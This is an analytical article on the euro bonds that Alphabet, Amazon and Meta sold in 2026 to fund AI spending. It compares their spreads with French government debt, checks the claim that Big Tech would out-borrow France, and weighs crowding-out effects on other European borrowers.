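| Sale | Notes due | Coupon, or yield where stated |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, April 2025 | 2045 | 3.875% |
| Alphabet, November 2025 | 2044 | 4% |
| Amazon, March 2026 | 2045 | 4.45% |
| Alphabet, May 2026 | 2045 | 4.5% |
| Alphabet, November 2026 | 2045 | about 5.29% (yield) |
| Meta, November 2026 | 2044 | 6.05% |

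Amazon and Alphabet paid almost the same rate in the spring. Alphabet paid about 0.8 percentage points more in November than in May, a bigger rise than in the thirteen months before May.

东方财富网's *Alphabet势将通过欧元债券发行筹集60亿欧元 付出更高溢价吸引买家* (2026) links the higher yields in November to a sell-off in credit markets over the pace of AI spending. Interest rates had also risen for everyone, which explains part of the increase.

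Alphabet's medium-length bonds give a rough idea of how much each cause contributed. *Alphabet Inc. EO-Notes 2025(25/31)*, a price page from the German exchange Börse Stuttgart, shows that the company's 2031 notes yielded 3.29% on 3 June 2026. That was 0.61 points more than a Bund, so the Bund yielded 2.68%. In November, Alphabet's new six-year notes paid 0.90 points over mid-swaps. The six-year swap rate was then about 3.3%, judging by the yield and spread on the notes Meta sold two days later, so Alphabet's notes yielded about 4.2%.

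Alphabet's cost of borrowing for five or six years rose by about 0.9 percentage points between June and November. About 0.6 points came from higher interest rates generally, and about 0.3 from the extra yield investors wanted from Alphabet in particular. The split is approximate because the June spread is measured against Bunds and the November spread against swaps, though the two reference rates were only about 0.03 points apart for nine-year bonds in March. November's new notes also ran for slightly longer and probably included a new-issue premium.

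Even so, the spread grew by half, from about 60 to 90 basis points. It had started to rise well before technology shares fell in October. By August, Duquerroy and colleagues had observed spreads on the hyperscalers' euro bonds rising at all maturities while other companies' spreads stayed stable. The increases followed news of higher AI spending and further bond sales.

The choice of reference rate matters more for the long notes. Alphabet's 2045 notes paid 185 basis points over mid-swaps in November but about 170 over Bunds, because long Bunds yielded more than swaps of the same maturity.

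### Why Meta drew record orders and still paid more than Alphabet

Meta and Alphabet sold their bonds two days apart, so changes in general interest rates explain little of the difference in what they paid. On bonds maturing in about six years, Meta paid 135 basis points over mid-swaps and Alphabet paid 90, according to 东方财富网's *Meta首次进军欧元债券市场 530亿欧元认购需求创历史纪录* (2026). On bonds maturing in 18 or 19 years, Meta paid 263 basis points and Alphabet paid 185, Ehsan reports. Between those maturities, Meta's 2038 notes yielded 5.426%, while Alphabet's 2039 notes yielded 4.894%.

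Ehsan's comparison puts Meta's spreads at 1.39 to 1.50 times Alphabet's, depending on the maturity, which is consistent with accounts of the sale that give the ratio as 1.4 or 1.5. On the 2044 notes, the extra yield of about 0.76 percentage points costs Meta roughly €13m a year.

Investors seem to have judged Meta riskier than Alphabet by a similar proportion at every maturity. Meta's spread was 1.5 times Alphabet's at six years and 1.42 times at 18 or 19. The gap between them widened from 45 basis points to 78 over that range, which fits Ehsan's suggestion that lenders charge the most for the years in which the returns on AI are hardest to forecast. But Alphabet's own spread also doubled, so investors don't seem to have been especially worried about Meta's distant future.

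Credit ratings explain some of the difference. S&P rates Alphabet AA+ and Meta AA-, two steps lower. Moody's puts them one step apart, at Aa2 and Aa3. On 30 October, five days before the euro sale, S&P changed its outlook for Meta from stable to negative. Meta kept its AA-, but a negative outlook means S&P may lower the rating over the next couple of years. *메타, 미·유럽서 잇따라 회사채 발행⋯34조원 조달* (정, 2026) attributes the change to the risk that more AI spending will weaken Meta's cash flow. Both agencies had a stable outlook for Alphabet.

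Meta also took on about $25.1bn of debt in two days by selling dollar and euro bonds, equal to 30% of the $83.67bn it owed at the end of September. European investors had bought Alphabet's euro bonds four times by then but had never bought Meta's, so they may also have asked Meta for extra yield as a new borrower.

Investors ordered so many of Meta's bonds because they place orders at the yield on offer, and Meta's banks began with a generous one. The banks first suggested about 140 basis points over mid-swaps for the shortest notes and about 370 for the longest, according to 每经网's *Meta启动首次欧元债券发行* (2026). Alex Temple, a fund manager at Allspring Global Investments, thought the bonds were so cheap for their credit rating that it was hard not to take part, but he remained cautious because of how much money the companies would need the following year.

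With so many orders, the banks cut the spreads to 103 and 333 basis points, 37 lower at each end. 东方财富网 reports that only five of those 37 basis points came off in the final step. If the banks cut every tranche by the same amount, Meta saved about €33m a year compared with the first offer. Its bonds still paid far more than Alphabet's.

Meta could perhaps have paid less, since it had almost six times the orders it needed. But investors had probably inflated their orders, and some would have left if the banks had cut the yield further. Meta will probably need the same investors again and may have preferred to leave them with a profit. Ehsan proposes watching whether Meta's spreads move towards Alphabet's once the bonds are trading. If they do, Meta paid more partly because it was a new borrower, and its next bond sale should cost it less.

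CreditSights welcomed the sale as a chance for euro investors to diversify their technology holdings, but advised them to keep some money back. It expects technology companies to sell more bonds over the next few years, possibly at better prices for buyers.

Meta's euro bonds cost 15 to 20 basis points more than its dollar bonds at short and medium maturities, and almost 100 more at the longest, according to 东方财富网. The euro coupons were lower, so the comparison must be of spreads or of costs after a currency swap. Either way, Meta saved much less by borrowing in euros than the half a percentage point one would expect from interest rates in the spring, and it probably saved nothing on its longest notes.

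Alphabet had borrowed for nearly as long in May on much better terms. Its banks first offered the 2063 notes at about 205 basis points over mid-swaps, according to *Alphabet Sells €3B Euro Bonds at +205bps*, a short market report from before the sale grew to €9bn. Final spreads are rarely wider than the first offer, so Meta paid at least 128 basis points more for its 2065 notes. Some of the difference reflects the worse market in November. European insurers and pension funds evidently want long bonds, but their demand is limited and the price they accept depends on the company.

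### What lenders could lose without a default

Someone who buys a bond and has to sell it early can lose money even if the company never misses a payment. The danger is greatest for the longest bonds. Amazon's notes due in 2064 have a coupon of 4.85%. If the yield that investors want on them rises to 5.85%, the price per €100 of face value becomes:

4.85/1.0585 + 4.85/1.0585² + … + 4.85/1.0585³⁸ + 100/1.0585³⁸ = 84.88

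An investor who paid €100,000 would have a paper loss of about €15,100, or slightly more than three years' interest.

Bond investors estimate such losses from a bond's duration. To calculate it, they first average the wait for each of the bond's payments, weighting each payment by its value today. For the 2064 notes the average is about 18 years, much less than the 38 years to maturity, because the coupons arrive every year and the final repayment is only about €17 of every €100 of the notes' value today. Dividing by 1.0485 (one plus the yield) gives a duration of about 17. A rise of 0.1 percentage points in the yield therefore lowers the price by about 1.7%. A rise of a full percentage point lowers it by 15% rather than 17%, because the price becomes less sensitive as the yield rises.

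The same one-point rise would have hurt buyers of Amazon's shorter notes much less.

| Amazon notes due | Coupon | Fall in price if the yield rises by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| 2035 | 3.7% | 7.2% |
| 2045 | 4.45% | 11.7% |
| 2064 | 4.85% | 15.1% |

Investors have already had losses of this kind. The 2031 euro notes that Alphabet sold in November 2025 were priced at 97.984 on the Stuttgart exchange the following June. The drop of about 2% was more than the interest the notes had earned by then. Investors who bought Alphabet's 2045 notes in May 2026, with their 4.5% coupon, have probably done worse. Six months later the company was offering about 5.29% on new notes due in the same year, and at that yield the May notes are worth about 91, a loss of 9%, or two years' interest. Dollar investors did no better. Kitson reports that an Alphabet dollar bond due in 2031 was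 trading at about 95.43 in early November.

How much this matters depends on the lender and on why the yield rose. When general interest rates rise, an insurer's long bonds lose value, but so do the payments it owes in thirty years, and the two roughly cancel out. If investors' opinion of Amazon worsens and only its spread widens, the bonds lose value but the insurer's obligations don't. The insurer can at least wait for repayment, whereas a bond fund may have to sell at the low price if its clients want their money back.

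The two causes can also reinforce each other. Winnie Cisar of CreditSights told Marketplace that if interest rates kept rising, investors would worry more about whether a company could cope. They would then ask for a wider spread as well.

### What if a company could not pay?

The bonds are unsecured, so their holders have no claim on any particular data centre. In a bankruptcy, they would share what was left after lenders with collateral had taken what they were owed from it. Alphabet's November notes were for general corporate purposes, possibly including repaying older debt, and buyers were lending to the whole company rather than to an AI project.

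This protects them as long as the rest of the company does well, because Google can pay the interest from its advertising revenue even if its data centres earn less than expected. But the bonds will long outlast much of what the companies are buying, especially the short-lived equipment that makes up most of Microsoft's capital spending. Companies typically write servers off over five or six years, so Amazon will have replaced this year's machines about six times before it repays its 2064 notes. The land, buildings and power connections last longer. Repayment of the 2064 notes depends more on Amazon still being a healthy business in 38 years than on today's AI boom.

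The spreads look large as payment for default risk alone. Suppose lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, a common assumption for unsecured bonds, and so lose 60%. Meta's 2044 notes pay 2.63 points a year over mid-swaps, which would make up for a default risk of about 4.4% a year (2.63 divided by 0.6). Over 18 years, that implies a 55% chance that Meta defaults, which hardly any buyer of a bond rated AA- believes. Most of the spread must be payment for other things, above all the risk of a fall in price and the expectation that many more such bonds are coming.

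An insurer that can hold the notes until 2044 needs little protection against price swings, so the spread may be a bargain for it, but only if the rating is roughly right.

### Can the companies carry the debt?

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has "high confidence this will be monetized", The Next Web reports, but Amazon is a borrower, so he has reason to sound confident. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, has less at stake and also thinks the debt is manageable. He said it would look bad if the companies were borrowing "an order of magnitude more".

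Amazon's accounts support Luria's view. Including the bonds it has sold since March, Amazon owes about $165bn if it has repaid nothing. Its operations generate slightly more cash than that in a year, so it could in principle repay everything within a year if it stopped building. Its free cash flow is negative only because it chooses to invest so much.

That argument has two weak points. Some of the spending is no longer optional, because Alphabet has committed to $130.5bn of future lease payments, mainly for data centres, that are not yet on its balance sheet. It must make those payments from the same cash that pays its bondholders. The older businesses may also weaken. Kitson attributes the slow growth of Google's search business in the September quarter to AI summaries, which reduced traffic. If AI hurts search and the data centres earn little, Alphabet's debt will look much larger relative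 to its earnings, even if it borrows nothing more.

Jason Pompeii of the rating agency Fitch doubts the demand that is supposed to pay for the AI spending, describing it to Bloomberg as "a lot of demand hype that is very aspirational". In July, Vishal Khanduja of Morgan Stanley thought the market was undervaluing credit risk. Spreads have since widened, so investors now receive more for taking that risk.

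The margin Luria describes is also shrinking. The five companies owed roughly $700bn in July, so ten times that would be about $7tn. The Next Web mentions a forecast that the whole AI debt market, not just these five companies, could reach that amount by 2029. Goldman Sachs forecasts $400bn of hyperscaler bonds in 2027, which would leave the five companies far below $7tn.

The Next Web cites Intel as a warning. The chipmaker borrowed heavily for years, missed the boom in AI chips, and needed help from the US government and an investment from Nvidia. The comparison is imperfect because the hyperscalers are borrowing to be part of that boom. But Intel's decline is still relevant to anyone lending until 2064, because it shows that a dominant technology company can lose its position within a decade or two.

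S&P still has a lot of confidence in these companies. Microsoft has the top rating, AAA, followed by Alphabet at AA+, Amazon at AA and Meta at AA-. Oracle, which has no euro bonds left, is six steps below Meta at BBB-. Meta would have to fall seven steps to lose its investment-grade rating, so if S&P followed its negative outlook with a downgrade, few funds would have to sell their Meta bonds, though the bonds would be worth less.

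Duquerroy and colleagues' warning that the agencies may be relying on mistaken assumptions about revenue and debt applies to all of these ratings. Nobody has seen how AI data centres perform over a full business cycle, so agencies have to estimate their earnings with few guides beyond the companies' own forecasts. S&P has already revised its opinion of Oracle and Meta because of their AI spending. Investors demanded a higher yield from Meta before any downgrade, and in November the yield was high enough for Temple to call its bonds cheap for their rating. Either the bonds were a bargain or investors had begun to treat the AA- rating as too generous.

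## Did Big Tech borrow more than France?

The hyperscalers did not borrow more than France in euros. They sold €38.5bn of euro bonds in 2026, about an eighth of the €310bn that the French state planned to raise that year. The claim that they were on track to "out-borrow France" started as a forecast about companies and did not include French government debt.

### How the claim changed

On 1 June 2026, Bahceli reported that Morgan Stanley expected the hyperscalers to borrow around €50bn in euros over the year. This "could help lead the U.S. to overtake France" as the largest source of corporate debt in the euro zone. The ranking adds up all companies' euro bonds by home country, so the American total includes drug companies and soft-drink makers as well as Amazon.

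Invezz's *Big Tech taps global bond markets as AI infrastructure costs surge* (2026), a retelling from the same day, kept this meaning when it said the borrowing could make "US companies" the largest source.

By 10 July the claim's meaning had changed. The Next Web took the €50bn forecast from TechFundingNews, a website about start-up finance, and added that this amount would put "US Big Tech" itself ahead of France. It gave no separate source for the ranking, so either website could have made the mistake. The summary at the top of The Next Web's article left out the word "corporate".

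| Version | Who would lead | In what | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahceli, 1 June | The United States | Corporate debt in the euro zone | "could help lead" |
| Invezz, 1 June | US companies | Corporate debt in the euro zone | "potentially" |
| The Next Web, text | US Big Tech | Corporate debt in the euro zone | "would make" |
| The Next Web, summary | Five companies | Borrowing of any kind | "on track to" |

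Most readers would take "France" on its own to mean the French state, which borrows far more than any company. Someone who read only the summary would have believed a claim that Morgan Stanley never made.

### American and French companies

The version in the text of the July article can't be right either. According to Karoui's note for PIMCO, the hyperscalers made up 1.2% of the euro corporate index in early August. All US companies made up 20.12% of a similar index, according to Morningstar. Big Tech therefore accounted for roughly a seventeenth of the US total. If the United States still had to overtake France, the French total was even larger.

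New bond sales support the same conclusion. By Bui's count, US companies raised €84.1bn in euros in 2025 up to 21 November. If France was the larger source that year, its companies sold more than that, and €50bn from the hyperscalers would have been well below the French total.

Morgan Stanley's own version is harder to test, because "source" could refer to the bonds outstanding or to the bonds sold in a year.

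If the claim refers to bonds outstanding, the hyperscalers alone could have moved the United States past France only if France's lead was small. Their €50bn is 1.4% of a market of about €3.5tn, so the lead had to be less than that. Morningstar's index shows how little such sales change a country's share. US companies started 2026 at 19.58%, and adding the €23.5bn that Amazon and Alphabet sold in the first half of the year would raise this to 20.12%, the share Morningstar reports. The match is partly luck, since other companies were also selling and repaying bonds. The €15bn sold in November would add about a third of a percentage point more.

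If "source" means sales in a single year, the hyperscalers matter much more. Bahceli put euro borrowing by non-financial US companies at more than €60bn by 1 June. The November sales by Alphabet and Meta bring the total to at least €75bn, not counting sales by other US companies after 1 June. Those other companies had been borrowing about €7bn a month. If they borrowed at half that pace from June to November, the American total would be close to €100bn.

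The ranking may depend on whether banks are counted. The €60bn excludes them, but Bahceli describes the comparison with France as one of "overall corporate debt", which suggests that Morgan Stanley included them there. Morningstar describes the euro market as concentrated in financial companies, utilities and traditional industrial firms. Several of Europe's largest banks are French, including BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole and Société Générale, and they sell euro bonds all year round. American banks also borrow in euros, but their main currency is the dollar, so excluding banks would probably help the United States in the ranking.

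Nobody seems to have published a count that shows whether the United States overtook France in 2026. It plausibly did, since American borrowers had a record year. But the hyperscalers borrowed €11.5bn less than Morgan Stanley had forecast, and if the two countries' totals were close, that shortfall could have kept France ahead.

### The French state

Agence France Trésor, the finance ministry agency that borrows for the French state, set a target of €310bn of medium- and long-term bonds for 2026, "net of buybacks" (*Indicative State financing programme for 2026*, 2025). The hyperscalers' €38.5bn equals 12.4% of that. France sells about €6bn of bonds in an average week, so it takes about six and a half weeks to borrow what the hyperscalers borrowed all year. Even the full €50bn would have been 16% of the French programme.

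A state sometimes buys back its own bonds a year or two early, so that it has less to repay all at once. Issuance "net of buybacks" subtracts only these early purchases. In 2025 France sold €347.7bn of medium- and long-term bonds and bought back €47.6bn of bonds due in 2026 and 2027. Agence France Trésor's *Monthly bulletin July 2026* (2026) lists €347.7bn of issuance and a net programme of €300bn. France used much of that €300bn to repay bonds that fell due in 2025, so it isn't net supply.

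The result for the whole of 2026 is not yet known. If France buys back as much debt as it did in 2025, it will have sold around €358bn in gross terms, and the hyperscalers' share will fall to just under 11%.

MNI, a financial news service, lists the 2026 plans of other European borrowers. The 2025 figures for Germany, Italy and the EU in this table are rounded.

| Borrower | Raised in 2025 | Plan for 2026 | €38.5bn as a share of the 2026 plan |
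|---|---|---|---|
| France | €347.7bn gross, €300bn net of buybacks | €310bn net of buybacks | 12% |
| Germany | about €290bn | €350bn to €355bn | 11% |
| Italy | about €350bn | €350bn to €360bn | 11% |
| European Union | about €150bn | €160bn | 24% |

France's borrowing programme grew by about 3% from 2025 when both years are measured the same way. It looks about a tenth smaller in MNI's list because the planned €310bn is net of buybacks, while the €343.5bn raised in 2025 is gross.

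The hyperscalers sold €38.5bn of bonds in euros in 2026. Germany alone planned to raise about €60bn more than in 2025. All the euro-area states and European bodies on the list planned to raise about €1.66tn, so the hyperscalers' sales were equal to 2.3% of that total.

The gap is even wider for total debt. Raul Sampognaro (2026), an economist at the French research institute OFCE, calculates in *Quel est le coût pour les finances publiques du spread de taux* that interest on the French state's debt came to €61.4bn a year at the start of November 2026, at an average rate of 2.10%. Dividing the interest by the rate gives a debt of about €2.9tn. The hyperscalers' 2026 debt sales equal 1.3% of that. The roughly €54bn they owed in euros after Meta's sale equals 1.8%, and is less than France pays in interest each year.

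### Counting every currency

The claim is much closer to the truth if it covers the five companies' borrowing in all currencies. They sold about $300bn of bonds in 2026, or roughly €260bn, which is more than four-fifths of the French programme. Goldman Sachs forecasts $400bn for 2027, or more than €350bn at November's exchange rate. If France's programme stays near €310bn, the hyperscalers would sell more bonds than the French state that year.

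The hyperscalers have probably already overtaken France in net borrowing, because France spends a large part of what it raises on repaying old bonds. By early August, the hyperscalers had sold about $132bn of dollar bonds in 2026. Their net supply in dollars was nearly $120bn, so they had repaid only about $12bn. At that rate, their net borrowing for the year would be about $280bn, or €240bn.

Sampognaro projects interest of €78.8bn on France's debt in December 2027, at an average rate of 2.52%. That implies a debt of about €3.13tn, which is €200bn more than fourteen months earlier, or an increase of roughly €175bn a year. The projection is for 2027, but France would have had to add far more than that to its debt in 2026 to match the companies.

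This doesn't make the July article correct, because the article was about American companies crowding into European credit markets, and most of the $300bn came from investors in the dollar market. It is still remarkable that five companies probably added more to their bond debt in a year than did France, the euro area's second-largest economy.

### Who pays more to borrow?

In the spring of 2026 the French state could borrow more cheaply than Amazon or Alphabet. By November it was paying more than Alphabet.

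Some company bonds have no French bond of the same age and maturity to compare with. The closest match for Amazon's long notes of March is an OAT (a medium- or long-term French government bond) due in 2057. France sold it a month earlier at a yield of 4.439%, according to Agence France Trésor's *Launch of the new OAT 4.40% 25 May 2057* (2026). Where marked, the table gives the coupon on the companies' notes instead of the yield at sale, which is normally very slightly higher.

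| Date in 2026 | Borrower | Bond due | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 February | French state | 2057 | 4.44% |
| 11 March | Amazon | 2045 | 4.45% (coupon) |
| 11 March | Amazon | 2064 | 4.85% (coupon) |
| 5 May | Alphabet | 2045 | 4.5% (coupon) |
| 5 May | Alphabet | 2063 | 4.8% (coupon) |
| 2 November | Alphabet | 2039 | 4.89% |
| 3 November | French state | in ten years | 4.94% |
| 3 November | German state | in ten years | 3.31% |
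| 4 November | Meta | 2035 | 4.9% (coupon) |
| 4 November | Meta | 2038 | 5.43% |

Amazon paid the same yield to borrow for 19 years as France had paid to borrow for 31. A 31-year Amazon bond would have yielded about 4.7%, based on a straight line between the yields on its two long tranches. That is a quarter of a percentage point more than the French bond. Some of that gap may be because war in the Middle East unsettled markets in the month between the sales.

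The same method gives about 4.7% for Alphabet in May. Sampognaro says the general rise in government yields began in the summer, so the gap with France was probably still about a quarter of a point.

In November, Alphabet borrowed until 2039 at a yield slightly below that of a ten-year French government bond. Longer loans usually cost more, so the gap for loans of the same length is larger than the table shows. Alphabet's six-year notes sold the same day yielded about 4.2%. A straight-line estimate between the two Alphabet yields gives a ten-year yield of about 4.6%, or 0.3 percentage points below France's. Meta's ten-year yield works out at about 5.1%, slightly above France's.

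### What happened to French bonds in the autumn

The gap between French and German ten-year yields is the usual measure of how much riskier investors think France is than Germany, since both states borrow in the same currency. It averaged 0.53 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, according to Sampognaro. It reached 0.8 points after President Emmanuel Macron dissolved parliament in June 2024, then rose further with each political upset.

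The French government's 10-year bond yield rose much further in October 2026. It passed 5% for the first time since 2002, Euronews' *French government 10-year bond yield tops 5% for first time since 2002* (2026) reported on 21 October. The next day it touched 5.14% and the gap with Germany's yield reached 1.74 percentage points, the widest since the euro-area debt crisis of 2011, according to Reuters' *French debt risk premium reaches euro zone sovereign crisis levels* (2026). Investors doubted that France could repair its public finances. The government was struggling to pass a budget, a presidential election was due the following year, and street protests had become serious enough for ministers to plan to deploy troops.

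The selling paused on 26 October, after the rating agency Moody's spared France a downgrade (Reuters, *French bond selloff eases as country spared ratings downgrade*, 2026). On 3 November, between Alphabet's sale and Meta's, the gap was still 1.63 points. According to Bentzien (2026) in *EZB*, the ECB attributed France's higher spreads to investors' perception of the risk.

Market yields affect only new bonds, so France's total interest bill rises slowly. The average French bond has more than eight years to run. In 2025, France sold medium- and long-term debt at an average cost of 3.14%, according to Agence France Trésor (2026). Leaving new deficits aside, Sampognaro calculates that about 15% of the debt needs refinancing within a year and 73% within ten. If November's yields lasted, the average rate on the debt would rise from 2.10% to 2.40% in one year and 4.17% in ten. By the end of 2027,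 the yield gap with Germany would be costing France an extra €7.4bn a year.

Meta has no old, cheap euro debt to bring down its average rate. The yearly interest Rijo calculates on Meta's €9bn works out at 5.3%, two and a half times France's average rate. On new ten-year loans, Meta and France were paying about the same rate.

### Why a lower-rated state can pay less

France paid less to borrow than Amazon in the spring despite a lower credit rating. S&P and Fitch had cut France to A+ in the autumn of 2025, while Moody's had left it at Aa3, one step higher. On S&P's scale, France is one step below Meta, two below Amazon and three below Alphabet.

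A rating is an opinion about whether a borrower will repay on time. Investors also care about how easily they can sell a bond and what else they can do with it, and government bonds have the advantage on both counts.

French government bonds are much easier for investors to sell than Big Tech's. France initially sold €8bn of its 2057 bond, and about 450 investors placed orders for more than €135bn. Meta's six tranches drew €53bn of orders, the record for a corporate sale in euros. Investors inflate their orders for government bonds too, so the French orders, at 17 times the amount sold, overstate real demand. A French bond also tends to grow after its launch, because Agence France Trésor sells more of its existing bonds at auctions almost every month. Alphabet's 2063 notes total €1.25bn, according to Cleary Gottlieb. An insurer that wants to sell €100m of them has to find buyers for 8% of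 the tranche, and may have to cut the price to do so. The same amount of the 2057 bond was little more than 1% of the initial sale.

European regulation also favours government debt. Banks in the European Union need no capital against the risk of default on euro-area government bonds, but they need some for any corporate bond, however good its rating. The difference matters most for insurers, which buy much of the long debt. Under Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurers, the standard formula sets no capital charge for the spread risk of a French government bond. For an AA-rated corporate bond with a duration of 17 years, like Amazon's 2064 notes, the charge is roughly €12 for every €100. If the insurer's shareholders want a return on that €12 five percentage points above the safe rate, the charge costs €0.60 a year, or 0.6 percentage points of yield. Insurers get a reduction for spreading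 their risks, so the real cost is lower, but it could easily account for the whole quarter-point gap between Amazon's yield and France's.

Investors can also use government bonds as collateral. A bank or fund that needs cash for a few days can borrow nearly the full value of its French bonds, because almost every lender accepts them and their price is easy to check. It can usually borrow less against a corporate bond, and fewer lenders will accept one. Investors accept a lower yield on a bond that they can easily borrow against.

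France's last advantage is that it can tax everyone who lives or trades there, while Amazon has to persuade customers to pay it. But France can't create euros to repay its debts, as a country with its own currency could. The autumn's protests and budget disputes also showed investors that the power to tax is worth less when a government can't get a budget through parliament. Lenders may also expect other European countries to help. Giada Giani, an economist at Citi, told Reuters that many people think European institutions are stronger than they were 15 years ago, which should make a joint response easier, but that growing Euroscepticism limits such a response.

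The French government's money problems largely spared Alphabet because France is only one of its many markets. A French company with the same accounts would probably have paid more to borrow, since a government short of money is likely to seek it first from domestic companies.

In November, French bonds were still easier to trade than Alphabet's, and insurers and banks still got better regulatory treatment for holding them. Investors nevertheless wanted a ten-year yield about 0.3 percentage points higher from France than from Alphabet. The extra yield they wanted for the risk of lending to France must have been considerably larger than that, because these advantages lowered France's yield.

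## Do other European borrowers pay more because of it?

By August 2026, ECB economists had found hardly any sign that the hyperscalers' euro bonds made borrowing more expensive for other Europeans. Spreads on European corporate bonds rose in October, but investors had several other worries that month.

### How one company's bonds can raise another's costs

In their blog post of 31 August, Duquerroy and colleagues describe three ways crowding out could happen. One is that hyperscalers have to offer wider spreads to attract enough buyers for the additional bonds, and companies with similar ratings may have to match those spreads. An insurer that can earn 90 basis points over mid-swaps from Alphabet has little reason to accept 70 from a European company with a slightly lower rating.

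Expected bond sales can have the same effect as actual ones, because investors who expect spreads to widen would rather wait to buy. Few European companies have ratings as high as Alphabet's, so most would be affected indirectly, as investors compare AA bonds with A bonds, and A bonds with BBB.

Investors also have limited money to invest. Suppose an insurer with no spare cash wants €100m of Meta's notes and sells €100m of a Spanish electricity company's bonds to pay for them. The sale lowers the price of the electricity company's bonds and raises their yield. The company will then have to pay a higher interest rate on its next bond, even though it is in an unrelated industry.

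Funds that track an index make the same switch automatically. If hyperscalers add €38.5bn of bonds to an index worth €3.5tn, they make up about 1.1% of the enlarged index. A tracking fund then has to sell about 1.1% of its other holdings to buy them, unless its clients put in new money or some of its old bonds mature.

Whether other European borrowers pay more depends on whether the pool of money available to borrow is fixed. Duquerroy and colleagues compare the pool to a pie. If it can't grow, every euro lent to Amazon is one that other borrowers have to do without or pay more to attract. If savers put more money into bonds, or foreign investors bring money in, the hyperscalers can borrow without leaving less for others.

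The total amount invested in euro bonds has some room to grow. Households in the EU save around €1.4tn a year, according to a European Commission figure that the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde (2026), cites in a letter to two members of the European Parliament. The hyperscalers' euro borrowing in 2026 equals less than 3% of that, although much of the €1.4tn goes into bank deposits rather than bonds. Lagarde also writes that euro-area investors absorbed the new bonds smoothly while adding to their holdings of government debt. This suggests that total investment in euro bonds was growing, but other borrowers may still have paid more if investors needed higher yields to hold more debt overall.

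The hyperscalers' share of new bonds is much larger than their share of the indices. By Duquerroy and colleagues' count, they account for just under 10% of the new euro bonds sold by non-financial companies, and Amazon and Alphabet were the two largest sellers in 2026. Their share of net supply, the part that investors have to find new money for, is larger still. The French bank BNP Paribas expects net supply of investment-grade corporate bonds in euros to rise by 83% to €192bn in 2027, according to Hedgeweek's *AI debt surge threatens European credit markets as bond issuance accelerates*, which summarises a Reuters report from November 2026. That implies net supply of about €105bn in 2026. The hyperscalers' €38.5bn, nearly all of it net, would be more than a third of that if BNP counts the same kinds of bonds.

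### What had happened by August 2026

Investors seemed to be charging hyperscalers more for borrowing so much, without charging other companies more. In Duquerroy and colleagues' comparison, which runs to 20 August, hyperscalers' spreads rose while those of other non-financial companies rated from AA to BBB stayed stable. Cover ratios for euro-area companies' new bonds had also stayed high all year, even after those for hyperscalers began to slip.

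Some European companies reportedly avoided selling bonds on the same day as a hyperscaler so they wouldn't compete for the same buyers. This was fairly easy in 2026, when the hyperscalers sold euro bonds on only four days. But a company that waits risks the market getting worse, and waiting would be harder if hyperscalers sold bonds every few weeks.

The post, which gives the views of its four authors and not those of the ECB, concludes that effects on other companies' access to the bond market "remain limited". Lagarde took a similar position in her letter of 6 November, writing that ECB analysis pointed to "only small and temporary effects" on the timing and pricing of similar corporate bonds. She cites the blog post for this, so her letter adds her authority as president but no new data.

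The comparison shows that other companies' spreads didn't rise, but nobody knows what they would have done without the hyperscalers' borrowing, and better data alone would not settle that. If spreads would otherwise have fallen by five basis points, European companies were already paying more in August because of the hyperscalers, even though the chart shows no rise.

Averages can also hide the effect on the companies most at risk. A European company that wants to borrow for twenty years competes with Alphabet much more directly than one that borrows for five, but there are too few of these long-term borrowers to affect an average much. Cover ratios exist only for bonds that companies sold, so they leave out any company that postponed a sale or borrowed from a bank instead. If the AI boom raised interest rates for everyone, the swap rate would rise too, and spreads wouldn't show the increase.

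In August, GlobalCapital's *All eyes on the hyperscalers* reported that established European borrowers were worried that a wave of autumn bond sales would raise their own borrowing costs. Many of them were paying very low spreads at the time, which left more room for a rise.

### What changed in the autumn

BNP Paribas estimated the likely effect in September, when its analysts forecast that spreads on euro investment-grade bonds would be six basis points wider by the end of the year and dollar spreads seven points wider, according to The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*. Viktor Hjort, the bank's global head of credit strategy, wrote that AI was taking credit markets "from bond scarcity to bond abundance". For the previous three years, his team had described corporate bonds as under-supplied.

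BNP's six basis points were a forecast, so The Next Web was premature in saying that European borrowers "are the ones paying" them. If the forecast came true, though, other borrowers would bear nearly all of the cost. The hyperscalers are such a small part of the euro index that a 30-basis-point rise in their own spreads would lift the average by less than half a basis point. On a €500m bond sale, six basis points is €300,000 a year.

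Hedgeweek reports that spreads on European investment-grade bonds then widened by 11 basis points in October alone, and cites concerns about bond supply and AI profits. No hyperscaler sold a euro bond between 5 May and 2 November, so any effect of supply must have come from sales that investors expected. The asset manager Fidelity International estimated that another €40bn to €60bn of technology bonds was on its way. But technology shares also fell in October, and French government yields passed 5%. French companies and banks are large borrowers in euros, and doubts about France would have widened their spreads even if no US technology company had borrowed in euros.

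The Chinese newspaper 环球时报 reported in *美元市场融资成本上升* (2026) that, by early November, the extra yield on large technology companies' debt over other investment-grade bonds was the highest since 2003. Investors were still demanding much more from the companies behind the AI boom than from other borrowers, whereas a simple shortage of money would have led them to demand more from everyone.

Some European companies began to sell bonds of five to seven years instead of the usual ten. 金融界's *Alphabet申请发行最多60亿欧元票据，Meta考虑发债至少200亿美元* (2026) presents the change as a response to the hyperscalers' sales. This is plausible, because the hyperscalers sell mostly long bonds and a company can avoid competing with them by borrowing for a shorter time. A simpler explanation could be that long-term interest rates had risen, which made ten-year borrowing expensive for everyone. Either way, the company gets a lower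 coupon today but has to refinance three to five years earlier at whatever rate it can get then, a risk that an index of spreads doesn't capture.

The amounts borrowed may be another sign of crowding out. Hedgeweek puts technology-related bond sales in Europe at $39.3bn in 2026 up to early November, only about $2bn, or 5%, more than a year earlier. Yet Amazon and Alphabet had sold about $27bn of euro bonds by the end of October, $12bn more than Alphabet sold in all of 2025. If Hedgeweek's total includes those bonds, other technology companies must have sold roughly $10bn less than a year earlier. The hyperscalers may have deterred them, or these companies may have already borrowed what they needed in 2025, a very busy year for US companies in Europe.

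Ted Pick, the chief executive of Morgan Stanley, warned that capital spending on AI could reach $10tn to $15tn and might crowd out good companies that have nothing to do with AI, 金融界 reports. Pick's bank earns fees from arranging these bond sales, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm they do. But his figure covers AI spending in general and has no end date, so it is hard to use it to forecast European spreads.

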